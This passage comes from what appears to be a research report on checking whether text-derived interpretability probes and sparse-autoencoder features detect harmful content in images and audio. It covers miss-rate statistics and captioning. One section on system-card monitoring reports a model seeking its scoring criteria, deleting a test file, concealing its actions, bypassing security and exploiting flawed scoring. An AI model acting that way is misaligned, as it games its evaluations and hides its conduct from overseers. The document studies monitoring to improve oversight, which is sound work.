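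An auditor can also replace the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs, to check whether it still does its task. Rajaram and colleagues did this with dictionaries trained on captioned images. Replacing the activations at the image positions barely lowered accuracy on questions about pictures. Replacing them at all positions reduced accuracy to near chance, probably because the dictionaries were trained on captions and simple instructions, not multiple-choice questions. This test shows whether what the reconstructions leave out matters for the task, which the size of the reconstruction error doesn't show. It can still miss a rare hazard that no test question involves.

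### Text-derived probes in Anthropic's system cards

Developers already use such tools, mainly to find leads. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic describes emotion vectors derived from stories, vectors for personality traits, and features from a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested.

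The team periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the team removed groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most concerning groups that remained. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work.

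This procedure doesn't require a threshold with known error rates, because people check the important cases. But it can't show that unflagged transcripts are harmless. In one case, the model deleted a test file, and another method, which translates activations into sentences, indicated that the model was considering how a grader would react. The dictionary showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects the dictionary was too small to have learned one. A separate probe for awareness of being tested was noisy and agreed only weakly with the translated activations.

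Anthropic's descriptions of these methods and of the monitoring procedure don't mention validating the vectors or features on images or recordings. In one flagged episode, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as the model planned and carried out a workaround during a web browser task. That episode doesn't test whether the features would respond to the same content in a screenshot. Anthropic used the same kind of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7.

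Peiris points out that even the evidence from text has a gap. The card reports dictionary features but no emotion readings for episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, and emotion readings but no dictionary features for episodes in which repeated failure led the model to exploit flaws in how a task was scored. Running both methods on the same episodes would show whether an emotion probe can detect concealment at all. Repeating the comparison on matched text and screenshots would test how the change from text to images affects the results.

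### How many labelled images are enough

The most direct remedy is a labelled set of images or recordings, used to test the probe instead of training it. If the true miss rate is p, the probability that the probe misses none of n harmful images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Harmful images tested, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
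|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 300 images, one miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. Even if a probe caught all 60 of the unsafe pictures that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues made, that would show only that it misses less than about 5% of pictures of that kind.

Finding the harmful images takes the most work. If 1% of a collection is harmful, someone has to label about 30,000 random images to find 300. Searching with the probe would be quicker, but it would find mainly images that the probe detects, so the miss rate would look too low. The limit also applies only to images like those in the sample, not to new kinds of harm or images designed to avoid detection.

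Harmless images are much easier to collect than harmful ones. If a probe raises no false alarms on 300 of them, its false-alarm rate is probably below about 1%. An auditor can also use them to correct a general shift in the probe's readings, as D'Incà and colleagues did for refusal with images that had no content. But an auditor can't use harmless images to measure how many harmful ones the probe misses.

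### Training on several modalities, or captioning first

An auditor with enough labelled examples can also train the probe on images and sound. The probe then no longer relies on a direction learned from text carrying over, but it still has to be tested on new data. Synthetic speech like that used by Verma and colleagues is an easy source of examples, though not of harm expressed through tone of voice.

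In their text experiments, they also trained a classifier on half of 73 languages, including 20 artificial ones such as text in simple ciphers. Accuracy averaged 86% on natural languages and 73% on ciphers, and the model's activations for matching sentences were also less similar for ciphers. Comparing the model's activations for matched captions and images could therefore indicate in advance where a text probe is likely to fail, although a difference between two groups of languages is limited evidence.

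As with the image-trained safety filters, good results on one collection don't guarantee good results on another. ProCap, a detector trained on one set of harmful memes, had a macro-F1 of 80.8% on new items from that set. Saha and colleagues found that its score fell to 47.3% and 49.8% on two other sets. A probe trained on several modalities therefore needs a fresh labelled sample as much as a text-only probe does.

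The other option is to turn the image into text first. Of the 57 text pairs, which include the railing example, the three models judged 43, 39 and 28 correctly with the picture, 42, 38 and 24 with a caption instead, and 23, 16 and 10 with neither. Saha and colleagues also found that asking the open models to describe the picture and its text before judging them raised macro-F1 on MuPHI by an average of 17.5 points. But on a collection of real internet memes, the same instruction helped only three of the six open models, and it made GPT-5.5 slightly worse on both collections.

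A caption works only if it mentions the relevant fact. In the text pairs, that fact is usually the main subject of the picture, such as a cliff edge. In the image pairs, half of the edited regions cover less than 2.7% of the picture, so a caption could easily leave out a detail such as a crack in a helmet. In the experiments on Qwen3-Omni, replacing sound recordings with the model's own captions lowered its accuracy.

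Running a text probe on an image's caption is a practical way to screen images, because the probe can use a threshold set on similar captions. But the probe then measures how the model processes a written description, so it can't establish what the model represented when it received the picture itself, or whether its behaviour towards the picture had the same cause.
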